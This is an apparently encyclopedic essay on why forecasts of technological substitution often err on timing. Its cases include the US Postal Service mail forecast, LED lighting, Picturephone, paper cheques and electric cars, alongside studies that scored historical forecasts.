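# Why forecasts of technological substitution get the direction right and the timing wrong

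## What a substitution forecast says, and how its date can be wrong

Technological substitution occurs when a newer technology replaces an established one (the incumbent) or human labour in the same use. Cars replaced horses on the roads, and electronic calculators replaced slide rules. Governments, companies and workers try to forecast substitutions because factories, skills and careers tie people to an incumbent for decades. Many of these forecasts were right about the successor but wrong about the date, some too early and some too late.

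The US mail is a good example. In *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service*, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1982) advised Congress on how electronic messages would affect paper mail. It expected mail volume to peak within ten years and to fall below its 1981 level sometime in the 1990s. It thought that in 2000 the mail could plausibly total 70 to 110 billion pieces and the postal workforce could be 20 to 25 per cent smaller than in 1980.

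Electronic messages did replace letters for many purposes, but mail volume kept growing for another quarter of a century. The United States Postal Service's *Pieces of Mail Handled, Number of Post Offices, Income, and Expenses* (2026) lists 110.1 billion pieces in 1981 and 207.9 billion in 2000, nearly twice the top of OTA's range. Volume peaked at 213.1 billion in 2006 and first fell below its 1981 level in 2025.

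### Which technology, how completely, and when

A substitution forecast contains three claims, each of which can be wrong independently of the others: which technology wins, how completely it wins, and when. OTA was right about the winner. It also judged that two-thirds or more of the mail could travel electronically. By 2025 total volume was 49 per cent below its peak. First-class mail, the letters and bills that OTA expected to suffer most, was 59 per cent below its own peak, according to USPS's *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926* (2026), which leaves out parcels and international pieces from 2008 on. A fall from a peak is only a rough measure of the share that moved, since nobody knows how many letters people would have posted without e-mail. The claim about completeness still looks respectable, but the timing was off by about thirty years.

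Some forecasts have no date. In February 1963 the science writer Harland Manchester wrote in *The Reader's Digest* that new discoveries at General Electric (GE) "may someday make the electric light obsolete", and that the lamp of the future might be a speck of metal the size of a pencil point. GE's *Standing On Edison's Shoulders* (2012) reprints the passage as a prophecy of the light-emitting diode, or LED. Manchester was right about the direction, but because he gave no date beyond "someday", his forecast could never be late and couldn't help anyone decide when to close a bulb factory.

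A missed date can also make people doubt a forecast whose direction is right. Daly (2013), in a history of the Postal Service's digital ventures, recounts that in 2001 a postal spokesperson denied that e-mail was a threat, and that some people by then doubted the 1982 forecast. First-class mail volume peaked in 2001 and has since fallen by more than half.

### Four events that "when" can mean

Much confusion about timing comes from people dating different events. The capability date is the first year a technology can do the job to the required standard. The first-sale date is the first year someone can buy it. The dominance date is the year its share of use passes the incumbent's. The displacement date is the year by which the technology has reduced employment in the affected work by a stated amount.

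The history of the LED shows how far apart these can be. The GE physicist Nick Holonyak built a visible-light LED in 1962, but it glowed only red, which was enough for indicator lamps but not for lighting a home, so the capability date for household lighting was still to come. Fifty years later, Holonyak told GE that he had expected white light from these materials in perhaps a decade, and it took much longer. (He was recalling this expectation decades afterward, so it deserves less weight than OTA's written forecast.) But buyers could already get red LEDs. In a radio interview carried by KBIA (2012), Holonyak recalled that GE sold the red diode at the time for an "exorbitant price".

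LEDs came to dominate American homes more than half a century after that. In the government survey behind the US Energy Information Administration's *Nearly half of U.S. households use LED bulbs*, 4 per cent of households lit their homes mostly with LEDs in 2015, while 31 per cent relied mostly on incandescent or halogen bulbs. By 2020 the figures were 47 and 15 per cent.

The wording of a forecast determines which of these events counts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study that scored old predictions for a grant-making foundation, uses flying cars as an example. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because engineers had built some, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then did not. An enthusiast and a sceptic can both claim to have been right if neither specifies the event.

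Whether a new technology dominates depends on what one counts. EIA's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* gives three shares for 2024: 90 per cent of households had at least some LED bulbs, 63 per cent used mostly LEDs, and 37 per cent used only LEDs. The date when e-mail overtakes letters shifts by a decade or so depending on the measure. Columbia University's *Electronic Mail (Email), Fax and Postal Mail*, a collection of statistics from the period, includes a report that e-mails outnumbered letters at some point in 1996. It also includes projections by the Universal Postal Union, the international body for postal services, which measured shares of the whole communication market. By that measure, letters led e-mail by 19.6 to 5.2 per cent in 1995, and the Union expected them still to lead by 14.5 to 11.6 per cent in 2005.

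### Why jobs keep a different calendar

The displacement date is the hardest of the four to establish, and it matters most for forecasts about work. OTA forecast that the postal workforce in 2000 would be a fifth to a quarter smaller than the 667,000 of 1980, which implied roughly 500,000 to 534,000 workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* (2025) reports 885,600 postal jobs in 2000. Employment reached its low of 592,000 in 2014 and stood at 606,600 in 2024, so the predicted fall had still not happened 24 years after the forecast date.

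If losses are measured from the 1999 peak instead, a third of the jobs had gone by 2014. A displacement date therefore needs a stated baseline as well as a stated amount. The forecast and the figures used to check it must also count the same kinds of workers. USPS's *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* (2026) lists 528,458 employees for 2012, but it covers only career staff, while OTA's 667,000 included part-timers, so the 2012 figure doesn't show that OTA's forecast came true twelve years late.

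A headcount also can't be used to tell whether a workforce shrank "because of the technology". GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981), an earlier study by the congressional audit office, listed several other things that might shrink the workforce at least as much as electronic mail: sorting machines, customers who presorted their own mail, rival delivery firms, and a cut from six delivery days a week to five.

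Volume and employment diverge partly because a job is a bundle of tasks, and some of those tasks don't depend on volume. Sorting letters is a task that disappears if the letters do. But a rural carrier's job also includes driving the route, which takes about as long with a dozen letters in the van as with several hundred. OTA estimated that 86 per cent of the work of clerks and mail handlers varied with the volume of mail, but only 27 per cent of the work of rural carriers. It therefore expected the number of clerks and handlers to fall by two-fifths by 2000, and the number of rural carriers by a tenth.

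The reasoning was careful, but the forecast failed because it also depended on how much mail people would want to send. OTA extended past growth of 2 to 3 per cent a year and subtracted the mail it expected electronic messages to replace, without estimating future demand independently. Actual volume grew by about 3.4 per cent a year from 1981 to 2000, even after any losses to e-mail. A new technology can take share from an incumbent while the incumbent's total use and workforce are still growing.

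### The path from first use to common use

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or firm. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, put the average lag at 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, found an average of 41 years for a larger set of technologies. The lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. These lags end at first use, so they don't include the time a technology then takes to become common.

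Adoption after that point often follows an S-shaped curve. A few users with money, skill or a taste for risk adopt first, and the share rises slowly. It climbs steeply as the mainstream follows. Growth slows as cautious users join, and the curve flattens at a ceiling that may be well below full adoption. The logistic curve is the standard version of this shape and is steepest exactly halfway to the ceiling. OTA included an appendix on what it called the "Logistic Substitution Process".

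The shape of the curve can lead forecasters to underestimate or overestimate adoption. In 2015, after five decades, LEDs were the main lighting in only 4 per cent of homes. A straight line through that history would have put their dominance in most homes centuries away, but nine years later the share was 63 per cent. Someone who sees the first steep stretch of a curve can make the opposite mistake and assume that adoption will level off higher than it does.

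The S-curve also usually shows the number of adopters but not how much each one uses the technology. Fink and colleagues measure depth of use separately. In 1994, for instance, computers were in use in both Vietnam and the United States, but Vietnam had only as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years.

### Putting a number on the miss

The signed timing error is the actual year minus the predicted year. In Mullins's example, a forecaster expects an event in 1990 and it comes in 1987, so the error is minus three years. A positive error means that the event came later than forecast. For a forecast that gives a range, Mullins measures from the midpoint. OTA forecast that the drop below the 1981 level would come in the 1990s, and it came in 2025, so the error is about plus thirty years.

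A fair account of a set of forecasts needs both the average signed error and the average error with signs ignored. If a forecaster is ten years early on one technology and ten years late on another, the signed errors average to zero, which shows a lack of bias but not how large the misses were. Ignoring the signs gives an average miss of ten years, without the direction.

Neither works for an event that has not happened yet. At the end of 2024, OTA's volume forecast could not have been scored because there was no actual date to compare with the predicted one, so a tally of timing errors would have left out one of the worst. Statisticians call this censoring. It makes forecasters who name early dates look more accurate than they are, because their largest errors enter the data last. The error in OTA's workforce forecast can so far be recorded only as "at least plus 24".

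### Candidate causes

Why do the dates slip? The explanations on offer fall under six heads.

- The technology was not ready: it worked in a demonstration, or for part of the job, and fell short of what everyday users required.
- Complements were missing, a complement being anything else a user needs before the new technology is useful, such as charging stations, trained staff, software or a redesigned workplace.
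- The incumbent improved, so the newcomer had to beat a better rival than the one the forecaster had measured.
- Switching did not pay, because labour was cheap or because the old equipment still ran and its owners had already bought it.
- Habits and shared routines held, since people kept to the procedures that they and everyone they dealt with already knew.
- The forecaster had reasons to name an early date, such as a product to sell or a research budget to win.

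They overlap in practice. The car needed roads, fuel stations and repair shops, as Fink and colleagues point out, and until those existed it was also poor value for most buyers and an unfamiliar thing to plan a day around. OTA knew that electronic mail depended on complements, and expected the pace to follow the spread of office automation, home terminals and cheap printers. It warned that the shift would probably take decades, but knowing the cause of the delay did not let it work out how long the delay would last.

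All six causes make the event happen later than forecast. When it happens earlier, it is often because the same conditions favored the substitution. For example, the complements were already in place, or costs fell faster than anyone had planned for. People can also have reasons to forecast a late date, as a spokesperson for the incumbent does.

### What depends on the date

GAO explained in 1981 why the date mattered. If the postal workforce shrank over twenty years, retirements and ordinary departures could absorb the cuts without major layoffs, as they had absorbed the loss of almost 53,000 work-years since 1971. Making the same cuts in three years would have required dismissals. The Postmaster General replied that the projections were "guesstimates", and was right to be wary. If the post office had stopped hiring because of them, it would have had too few people to carry the record mail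 of the 1990s. But waiting for proof was also risky. OTA warned that by the time the losses showed up in the mail counts, most chances to take part in the new business would be gone.

Individual workers faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who became a postal clerk at 25 in 1982, against the advice the forecast implied, was 42 when postal employment peaked. A clerk who started at the same age in 1999 was 40 when a third of the jobs had gone, although the direction of the forecast was the same for both.

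Predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace human labour raise these questions again for far more occupations. Students choosing a long training need to know whether the work will still be there when they finish. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was therefore giving advice about a date when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Pension schemes that pay today's retirees out of today's wages can adjust far more easily to a payroll that shrinks over thirty years than to one that shrinks over five. Governments can mistime retraining money, spending it a decade before anyone needs it or a year after. All these decisions depend on the displacement date, whereas a demonstration that an AI system can do a task is evidence about the capability date.

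## Collections of old forecasts scored against what happened

OTA's mail forecast is one case, and anyone can pick a case to suit an argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who was looking into the record for the foundation that commissioned Mullins's study, complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that people who believe in long-range forecasts list a few old ones that look prescient, while doubters list a few that failed badly. The remedy is to score a whole collection of old forecasts, hits and misses together, by the same rule. Researchers have done this at least five times, for forecasts made between 1890 and 2000. Their headline success rates run from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of that spread comes from what they counted as a success.

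### How many came true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions Americans made in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. This count is lenient because it can include predictions running decades late. General technical knowledge had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field had none. People who expected things to stay as they were did about as well as people who expected change.

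In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", and a 4 or 5 meant the prediction was wrong. An item passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did. The panel gave some of its best marks to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

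"Not Yet" is the right mark for a forecast that names the right technology and the wrong date, but averaging the judges' marks makes these forecasts hard to identify. An item scores 3 if all eight judges mark it "Not Yet", but also if four think it came true and four think it was wrong. The judges disagreed a lot, especially over vague items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

Whether 45 per cent is a bad score depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates that these innovations would arrive before 2000. Muehlhauser (2017) took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He considered a milder reading, on which they agreed only that each item had a "great likelihood", perhaps 65 to 90 per cent. He decided against it because of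 a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If the main list was likelier than that, each of its items must have been above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even on the milder reading, though by less.

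Nobody polled other informed people in 1967 about the same 100 items, so there is no way to tell how hard they were to predict. This matters because forecasters can raise their success rate by predicting easy things.

### How close is close enough?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and later Mullins, counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. The horizon is the number of years between the making of the forecast and the date it names, so the tolerance is wider for longer-range forecasts. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 has a horizon of ten years and a tolerance of three, so anything from 1997 to 2003 counts. A forecast made in 1970 about 2000 has a tolerance of nine years, so anything from 1991 to 2009 counts. In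 Mullins's version, if the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. OTA's forecast that mail would drop below its 1981 level in the 1990s is a clear failure by this rule.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they were made. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for those eleven or more years ahead.

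Mullins found no such fall. Her sample was 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. All the forecasts were clear enough to assess and looked at least ten years ahead, and her team could check 435 of them. After she removed twelve with extreme timing errors, the success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 37 per cent beyond 20.

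The two studies agree better than they seem to at the ten-year mark, where Mullins's 34 per cent is not far below Fye's 38 or 39. Their results diverge after that. Differences in subject matter can't fully explain this. Fye's forecasts were all about technology, while more than two-thirds of Mullins's were about population, the economy and other matters, but the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample still succeeded only 37 per cent of the time. The choice of documents may matter more. Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind Mullins's study, picked them partly for signs of serious analysis. And Fye and colleagues had dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, whereas these made up most of Mullins's sample.

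The 30 per cent rule itself also props up the long forecasts. A wider window is easier to hit by luck. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed, assuming that the event could fall with equal probability in any of 59 years. For a ten-year forecast the answer is 12 per cent. For horizons of 21 to 36 years it rises from 23 to 38 per cent. So the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as luck, while the longest ones, at 37 per cent, may have done little better than luck. The flat success rate means that errors stayed roughly in proportion to the horizon. Measured in years, which is how a pension fund or a trainee experiences them, they can still grow. (Muehlhauser found Mullins's model of guessing unconvincing, and the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. That the window widens is simply how the rule works.)

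### Did the experts beat a guess?

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method was more accurate than an uninformed guess. Yet forecasts based on asking experts succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases (17 per cent), compared with 21 per cent for guesses, averaged over all horizons.

The odd conclusion comes from how Mullins set up the significance test. Her null hypothesis, the assumption to be rejected if the data were too surprising, was that a method was at least as good as guessing. For the experts the p-value was 0.30, meaning that someone who guessed at random would do this badly or worse about three times in ten. That is not surprising enough to reject the hypothesis, but failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true. The same 58 results are also compatible with experts who were somewhat worse than guessing. To show that experts were better, she would have had to start from the assumption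 that they were no better than guessing and reject it, which is impossible with a success rate below 21 per cent.

These forecasts are also weak evidence that experts are useless, because almost all of them came from one 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. RAND has since looked back at that study with some amusement. Bauman, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, recalls an expert who thought humans would breed superintelligent apes for "low-grade labor". The study also forecast a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but the population had already reached 7.8 billion when Bauman wrote, some 80 years before that date.

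Extrapolating numerical trends worked better, with 38 successes in 78 attempts. The gap between trend forecasts and expert forecasts is too large to attribute to chance, but the method may not be the cause. Most of the trend forecasts came from two documents, one on space technology and one on the growth of cities, and these subjects may be easier to forecast than the ones RAND asked its experts about.

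In Fye and colleagues' sample, more of the experts' forecasts had come true at some point than those of any other method, while quantitative methods came closest on dates. They inferred that experts are best at predicting *if* something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. But in Mullins's data, trend forecasts did better than expert forecasts on both questions. There, 52 of the 78 trend forecasts had come true at some date, compared with only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts.

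### Are forecasts more often too early or too late?

According to Mullins, long-range forecasts are as likely to give a date that is too late as one that is too early, and Fye and colleagues reported the same for the forecasts they studied. The averages in Mullins's results, weighted by the number of forecasts behind each, give an overall signed timing error of about minus one year. The average error is about six years when signs are ignored. On this evidence, forecasters make large timing errors but don't generally expect things too soon.

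However, these averages include only the 236 of 435 forecasts that had come true. An invented example shows how much such censoring can distort them. Suppose forecasters predict that ten events will happen in 2000, and someone scores the predictions in 2005. Four of the events have happened, with errors of −4, −2, +2 and +4 years, so the mean error is zero and the forecasters look unbiased. The other six have still not happened, so each is at least five years late. Together they add at least 30 years of error, which makes the mean over all ten forecasts at least +3 years, and it will keep rising until the last event happens.

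Mullins's averages are fragile in this way. Her 236 signed errors add up to about minus 231 years. After the cut of twelve, another 187 forecasts had no recorded timing error. If those turned out to be late by an average of only fifteen months, the overall lean towards early arrival would vanish. Many of the source documents were about the year 2000, and Mullins scored them in 2018, so a typical event still missing would be late by far more than fifteen months. But some of the 187 forecasts are of events that will never happen, which makes them wrong about direction rather than timing. Others predicted that things would stay the same, and Mullins didn't look for a date when those failed.

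Other choices shift the figures the opposite way. Of the twelve extreme errors that Mullins cut, nine were for events that came earlier than forecast and three for events that came later. Restoring all twelve would move the average signed error to nearly minus two years. But some of the early arrivals are hard to take seriously, because five of the twelve events had already happened when they were forecast. In 1964, for example, RAND's experts predicted that armies would be using a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984. The bazooka had entered service in 1942, which makes the error minus 42 years. As Mullins suspected, the experts probably had something else in mind.

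The forecasts that were kept in the data had a related problem. In 1975 NASA described the set of antennas that its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was correct, but it had already been correct in 1972, so Mullins scored it as a failure with an error of 13 years. Open Philanthropy pointed this out in its own criticism of the study, along with the reverse problem. Some forecasts had no timing in them, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and many of these went into the data with an error of zero. Artificial zeros make early and late errors look more balanced than they are. The foundation advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, and the data can't support the claim that forecasts err equally in both directions.

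Forecasts of a technology's cost can be tested more cleanly than forecasts of its arrival, because there is a cost to compare against every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made forecasts from historical cost data and compared them with the costs that followed. The errors mostly matched the spread that their model predicted, but at longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which suggests a slight bias towards optimism, at least for costs.

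These averages also can't include technologies that nobody foresaw, because there is no predicted date to compare with the actual one. Kott and Perconti considered this a profound limitation of the whole field, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to forecast. The scored collections leave out technologies that are still overdue as well, and no one has measured which omission is larger.

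### A working system or wide use

Kott and Perconti's own study has the best results in this literature. They collected forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. They reduced these to 81 statements, one of which was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead, and their average rating was 0.76. Fye and colleagues had found an accuracy of 14 per cent for forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead.

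These numbers measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally. This criterion dates when a technology first worked, or at most when it first went on sale. They deliberately left out wide use because armies often don't buy a new weapon until a war requires it, and they wanted to score the technology separately from the politics.

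Kott and Perconti also set a deadline but no earliest date. Under the 30 per cent rule, a system forecast in 1991 for 2020 must appear between about 2011 and 2029. A system finished in 2005 would fail that test but pass Kott and Perconti's, while one finished in 2025 would do the opposite. Partial credit also raised the average score slightly. But Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which made some statements harder to satisfy.

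They then applied a looser test, which counted a forecast as right if it had pointed to an area where researchers had made significant advances and were still working. By that measure, 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 per cent, were right. The average score for a working system was lower, at 0.76. The study has no figure for how many became common, which is where one would expect the largest drop. The looser test is also very easy to pass, as a forecast of fusion power would have passed it in any decade since the 1950s.

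Vague wording makes it easy to confuse one of these events with another. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What is now the internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The few attempts to score forecasts of how widely a technology would be used, rather than whether it would exist, are less solid. Kott and Perconti describe TechCast, a project that forecast the year when a technology would reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. For forecasts ten years ahead, it reported average errors of plus three and minus one years. That would be impressive, but the project apparently relied on experts' opinions, rather than counts of users, to decide whether a technology had reached 30 per cent.

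Forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than others in every study that separated them. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the items in computers and communication had come true, compared with at most 50 per cent in any other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. In Fye's collection, forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate, though the data did not show why. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing already had a long record of falling costs and rising capability, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons were "far from obvious".

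This advantage applies to forecasts of what the machines could do, but Wise found that predictions about the *effects* of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. A forecast that a machine will replace workers is a forecast of an effect, so it has to be right about employers, wages and demand as well as the machine, just as OTA's postal forecast had to be right about how much mail people would want to send. Success rates for computing hardware are therefore a poor guide to how well anyone can date the loss of jobs to computers.

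### Amara's law

People who discuss late technologies often cite Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, for many years. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, could not establish when or where Amara first said it, and reports that colleagues placed it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea goes back to at least 1965, when J.C.R. Licklider, a pioneer of computer networks, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Licklider called this "a modern maxim", so he evidently did not think it was his own.

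Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* offers an explanation for both halves of the law. It attributes the early disappointment to mundane obstacles that designers rarely see, such as procurement rules, compatibility checks and the need to train staff. It attributes the later surprise to thousands of firms and users experimenting in parallel, with combined results that nobody could have planned. This explanation makes the law plausible, but testing the law requires actual forecasts.

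If Amara's law applied to dates, events forecast for the near future should tend to happen later than predicted, and events forecast for the distant future should tend to happen earlier. Mullins plotted signed errors against horizons and saw no trend, but her shortest horizon was ten years, which Licklider would have counted as the long run. Fye's collection did include short horizons, and its errors were balanced overall. Both results suffer from censoring. The cost forecasts don't have this problem, and they count slightly against the law because progress at long horizons was slower than predicted.

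Amara spoke of effects, not of arrival dates or costs, so forecasts of dates and costs don't test his law. That leaves very little evidence for or against it. Wise did score predictions of effects, but a finding that they were less accurate would fit almost any pattern of error, including overestimates in both the short and the long run. The law also doesn't say how many years either run lasts, so a believer can always reclassify a contrary short-run case as long-run, or the reverse.

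Two different groups of people may be responsible for the two errors. In *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier post, Muehlhauser described his impression from reading many old predictions. Futurists were fairly good at predicting what would be feasible but often too optimistic about when, while educated people in general almost always underestimated what would be feasible at all. He was not reporting a count, but if his impression is right, "we" in Amara's law combines enthusiasts who expect things too soon with a wider public that doesn't expect them.

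The mail forecast fits only half of the law, because OTA expected the decline decades too soon but did not underestimate how far electronic messages would eventually shrink the mail.

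## Six products whose arrival was predicted too early or too late

A dataset of scored forecasts shows how far they missed but seldom why, because each forecast is a single line. Histories of individual products explain the misses better. Of the six products below, video calls, the end of the paper cheque and electric cars came later than forecasters expected. E-books are also taking longer than predicted to replace print, and may never do so. Mobile phones and solar power came sooner than expected.

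### Video calls

In 1969 Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, devoted an issue of its journal to the Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen. In the introduction to Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, executive vice president Julius Molnar predicted that "before the turn of the century" the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication, much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. BizTech (2017), quoting AT&T's own account, also gives 100,000 for 1975. Digital Trends gives 50,000 for that year but the same million for 1980, so the 1980 figure is the safer one to judge the forecast by.

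AT&T launched its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970. A year later the city had 33 sets. The service peaked at about 500 subscribers and had faded away by 1974.

Video calls eventually became common over the internet, on devices that people had mostly bought for other reasons. Skype added video in about 2006, and Apple put FaceTime on the iPhone in 2010. The number of Americans able to make video calls probably reached one million between those dates, so the projected date of 1980 was 26 to 30 years too early.

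That score depends on reading the forecast generously. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* distinguishes a service sold by one company, such as the Picturephone, from the whole class of such services, and points out that any one service is more likely to fail than the class. The projection was right but late only if it is read as a forecast about video calls in general, since it was wrong about AT&T's product. Even on that reading, Molnar's claim that video would *displace* voice calls hasn't come true, because people still make them in enormous numbers.

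BizTech quotes AT&T as saying that the huge costs drove business customers away. An additional set on the same line cost $50 a month (about $314 in 2016 money), and additional minutes cost 25 cents each. Prices were high because a Picturephone signal took up about 250 times the bandwidth of a voice call, so each customer needed two extra pairs of wires, with equipment every mile or so to correct the signal, and the exchange needed a separate video switch.

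Customers also had hardly anyone to call. Before the launch, AT&T had put 41 sets in Westinghouse's offices in Pittsburgh and New York, and Bell Labs reported that users were enthusiastic. But the trial tested demand under a condition that paying customers wouldn't have. Each trial user had up to 40 colleagues to call, whereas a paying customer in Pittsburgh in 1971 had 32 other sets to call, many of them on the desks of strangers.

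Cost and the shortage of other users explain more of the delay than a third proposed cause, which is that most people had little need to see the person they were talking to and some disliked being seen. Molnar knew that newcomers worried about how they would look on the screen, but expected the worry to wear off. Free video calls probably wouldn't have become so popular if lack of interest had been the main obstacle.

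### The end of the paper cheque

In the 1960s American banks had to sort every cheque and carry it back to the branch that had issued it. *How the Future Shaped the Past* (Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns, 2013) traces how bankers came to believe that computers would soon make this unnecessary. In 1966 the American Management Association promised that plastic cards and computer terminals would almost entirely replace cash and cheques by 1980. Dale Reistad, director of automation at the American Bankers Association, called a "checkless" system by 1980 "nearly inevitable". *The future ain’t what it used to be* (Skinner, 2023) quotes a history by Cobas, Mote and Wilcox, according to which Reistad told a conference in 1963 that the date would be 2000. If both reports are accurate, Reistad brought the date forward by twenty years as the idea caught on, which made his forecast much less accurate.

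The Federal Reserve's *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007) reports that Americans made 23 billion payments by cheque in 1971, 32.8 billion in 1979 and 49.5 billion in 1995. Electronic payments numbered 5.5 billion in 1979. They overtook cheques in 2003 according to a Federal Reserve announcement (2004), or in 2002 according to figures in Furst and Nolle's *Technological Innovation in Retail Payments* (2004). The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* still counts 9.2 billion cheques in 2024, which made up 4 per cent of non-cash payments by number but 17 per cent by value.

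The forecast was therefore 23 years too early if "checkless" means that electronic payments had overtaken cheques, and at least 44 years too early if it means that cheques had disappeared. Reistad's earlier forecast of 2000 would have been off by only three years under the first definition.

Anyone who scored the forecast in 2000 would also have got the trend wrong, because official estimates showed cheque use still rising. McAndrews and Roberds (2000) put the number of cheques at 65 to 70 billion a year. When the Federal Reserve surveyed the banks properly, it found about 42 billion. Cheque use had been falling since the mid-1990s. Furst and Nolle describe this finding, announced in 2001, as a "tremendous surprise".

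Electronic payments took so long partly because the technology wasn't ready in the 1960s. No electronic system had passed a trial of more than trivial size, and Clarke, in *The Payments System*, a 1970 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned that nobody had a reliable and affordable way to check who was ordering a payment. But this explains only the first part of the delay. In 1975 the card organisation that became Visa introduced a working debit card, which merchants would accept wherever they took its credit cards, but fewer than 1 per cent of its member banks issued it. Debit card use took off only in the mid-1990s, and by 2003 it was more than 80 times its 1991 level.

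The banks agreed that cheques should go but not on what should replace them. Large banks wanted private networks that they could charge rivals to use, small banks wanted shared ones, and the Federal Reserve wanted to keep its central role. There were about 14,000 banks in 1966, so no small group could settle the matter. George Mitchell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had been one of the most vocal in predicting the change. In *Effects of Automation on the Structure and Functioning of Banking*, Mitchell (1965) predicted that cheques would disappear "probably much sooner than most of us expect". Ten years later, in *Current Issues in the Development of the Payments System*, Mitchell (1975) blamed slow progress mainly on the number of independent institutions that did not coordinate, and said that neither the Federal Reserve nor the banks deserved high marks.

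Customers also had little reason to switch. In Mitchell's example, a payment costs half as much by cheque as in cash, and a tenth as much electronically. Customers have no reason to care about those differences if they don't see them in what they pay. People who paid by cheque even profited from the delay, because the money stayed in their accounts, sometimes earning interest, until the cheque cleared (economists call this float). McAndrews and Roberds estimated that the country would save $60 billion to $100 billion a year by giving up cheques, which is probably too high given their inflated count, but the person choosing how to pay saw little of that saving. Clarke's article has the best evidence that this mattered. Americans accepted automatic payment of their life insurance premiums when it came with a discount, while similar schemes without one failed.

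Later forecasters repeated the mistake. *Electronic Funds Transfer* (1980), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, called the earlier predictions premature but judged that they were "at last" coming true. Cheque use grew for roughly another fifteen years. In 2004 the Federal Reserve's manager for retail payments said in American Banker's *Contest Over* that the door to a chequeless society was "beginning to crack open".

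### Electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery cars. The quota was 2 per cent of their California sales in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. These legal targets rested on a forecast that good enough batteries would be ready in time.

In 1996, after a panel of battery experts reported that advanced batteries would come too late, the California Air Resources Board dropped its electric-car quotas for the years before 2003. It later loosened the 2003 quota, originally set at a tenth of new-car sales. Battery cars made up just under a tenth of new-car sales in California in 2021 and passed that share in 2022, 19 years later than the original quota required.

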